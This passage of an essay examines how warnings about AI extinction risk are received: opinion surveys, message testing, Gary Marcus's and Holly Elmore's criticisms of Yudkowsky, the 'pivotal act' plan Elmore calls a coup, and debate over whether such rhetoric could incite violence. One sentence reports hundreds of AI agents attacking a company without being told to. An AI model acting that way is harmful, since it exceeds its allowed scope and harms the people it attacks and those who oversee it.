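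The median estimate of the risk rose from 50 to 70 percent, which also makes the effect look bigger than it was. People chose a range, such as 40 to 60 percent, and the median moved up by one range. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of people gave the same answer both times. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the newcomers who changed their views so readily were a group of 15, and the 20 percent of experts who became less worried were two people. Still, Soares's bluntness evidently didn't put those newcomers off.

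Field gave the AI experts in his survey short texts on AI safety to read. They received an excerpt by Russell most favourably, but none of the texts clearly changed their opinions. Russell's sober manner may therefore have earned him more goodwill than agreement.

Professional communicators have begun to doubt that a campaign should open with extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to imagine exponential growth. In the summer of 2026, Engagious found that a longer story worked with both conservatives and liberals when it began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to the attack on Hugging Face, and ended with catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares put everyone's death in the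 title of their book, whereas Hinton spent part of his evening with Sanders at Georgetown talking about unemployment.

### Complaints from allies and opponents

In his 2026 essay *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus argues that talk of imminent AGI has done real damage. He says that people who meant to slow AI down gave the companies free publicity and helped convince the White House that language models were vital to the nation. He connects this with Anthropic's quarrel with Pete Hegseth, the head of the American military, after Amodei refused to let the military use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance or for drones that no human controls. Marcus also fears that nobody will listen when AGI does arrive.

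Some evidence supports the first part of this. Freethink quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, as saying that ideas from the forum had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies, and that a founder of DeepMind credited Yudkowsky for his decision to work on AGI. Habryka was boasting, but he had no obvious reason to claim credit for companies that his own community fears. But these people were probably attracted by the idea that AGI was possible and hugely important, which a calmer writer would also have spread.

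The charge of exaggerated dates fits Kokotajlo better than it fits Yudkowsky or Russell, who seldom name a year. Events have also weakened Marcus's premise. He reprints a 2025 passage in which he was "hard-pressed to find any domain" where language models truly acted without human intervention, but a year later hundreds of agents attacked a company without anyone telling them to. According to Liron Shapira, host of the online series Doom Debates, Marcus had come to think by October 2026 that at least OpenAI should pause.

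That month Shapira interviewed Holly Elmore, the founder of the campaign group PauseAI US. She shares many of Yudkowsky's goals but said he behaves in ways that "alienate and damage the reputation of the cause". She gave the example of a photograph that she felt had made it harder for her to work on AI safety in public. She also objected to his old plan for his institute to build a powerful AI and use it for a "pivotal act", a single step that would prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. Elmore regards this as an attempted coup against the rest of humanity. Shapira replied that Yudkowsky would probably have involved more people as he got closer, and that campaigners were asking too much of the man who had laid the foundation for their movement.

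Very little of Elmore's complaint is about how Yudkowsky phrases his warnings, so it is poor evidence that softer language would have helped him. Her account also makes it hard to believe that he had done lasting harm in Washington. Her volunteers visited congressional offices about four days after Coxon's resignation message, and she called the difference in their reception "wild", so any reluctance Yudkowsky had caused in those offices faded within days.

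A more serious charge is that Yudkowsky's language could get someone killed. In a debate that Shapira hosted, an anonymous opponent, who had paid Yudkowsky $10,000 to take part, warned that the "everyone dies" rhetoric might incite unstable people to attack AI researchers and their families. Yudkowsky answered that the risk of extinction was too high for him to keep quiet. Freethink makes a broader accusation, listing talk of burning down AI laboratories and shooting developers alongside talk of airstrikes on data centres. The airstrikes differ from the other two because Yudkowsky's article asked governments to enforce a ban, by force if necessary, as they do with other laws. It did not invite readers to act on their own.

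His own argument implies that attacking one researcher would save nobody, because another company would carry on. But an unstable reader may not follow the argument that far, and someone who is certain that everyone will soon die has less reason to wait for political action than someone who thinks the chance is 10 percent. Certainty could therefore matter more here than vivid language. Investigators would need to know what an attacker had read and believed beforehand to establish that certainty caused the attack.

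### Would softer warnings have been better?

One reply to these critics is that a person who expects everyone to die would mislead people by saying anything milder. This is a good defence of Yudkowsky's stated certainty, because he should give listeners his real estimate, but a weaker defence of the rest of what people call his tone. He could give the same estimate in flat language. He could also ask for a treaty without discussing nuclear war, though he would then leave out a risk that he thinks governments should accept.

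A milder warning doesn't guarantee a better reception either. Hubinger puts the risk far lower than Yudkowsky does, but Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that when he backed Coxon in September 2026, many commentators saw his support as a blunder or as marketing ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares. Axios pointed out that Hinton had been giving similar figures for years. People reacted to Hubinger's employer at least as much as to his words.

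Yudkowsky's defenders can also argue that his extreme demands made moderate ones easier to voice. The timing in 2023 partly supports this. The one-sentence statement on extinction came out two months after his TIME article and looked restrained beside it. But Hinton had spoken out a few days before the article, and GPT-4 was drawing wide attention.

The public hardly noticed the difference at first. The Observatory has repeatedly asked about 300 Americans to name three things that could cause human extinction within a century. Otto reports in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* that 7 percent mentioned AI in December 2022, 12 percent in April 2023 and 15 percent in April 2024. The three-point rise in the year after Yudkowsky's article is too small to distinguish from chance. The figure has since reached 24 percent, although Otto calls the method rough. Freethink observes that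 the warners had meanwhile begun to talk less about extinction and more about national security. They would have had little reason to do so if blunt talk had become easy.

Shapira's experience in Congress fits the defenders' theory better. A few weeks before Coxon resigned, one member's staff told him and another volunteer that a treaty was out of the question and joked about "face huggers", the monsters in the film *Alien*. After the resignation, staff asked how much money the government's AI safety institute should get. Staff who have refused a treaty may well find a budget request moderate. But newly frightened staff would probably have asked about the budget even if nobody had mentioned a treaty.

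By then, moderates had begun to sound blunt too. According to Chivers, Christiano warned that "most people could die" when he announced he was joining OpenAI's non-profit safety team. Yudkowsky had been saying much worse for years, which may have made it easier for Christiano to write that. But Christiano had already called this a serious possibility in 2023, and few politicians took notice.
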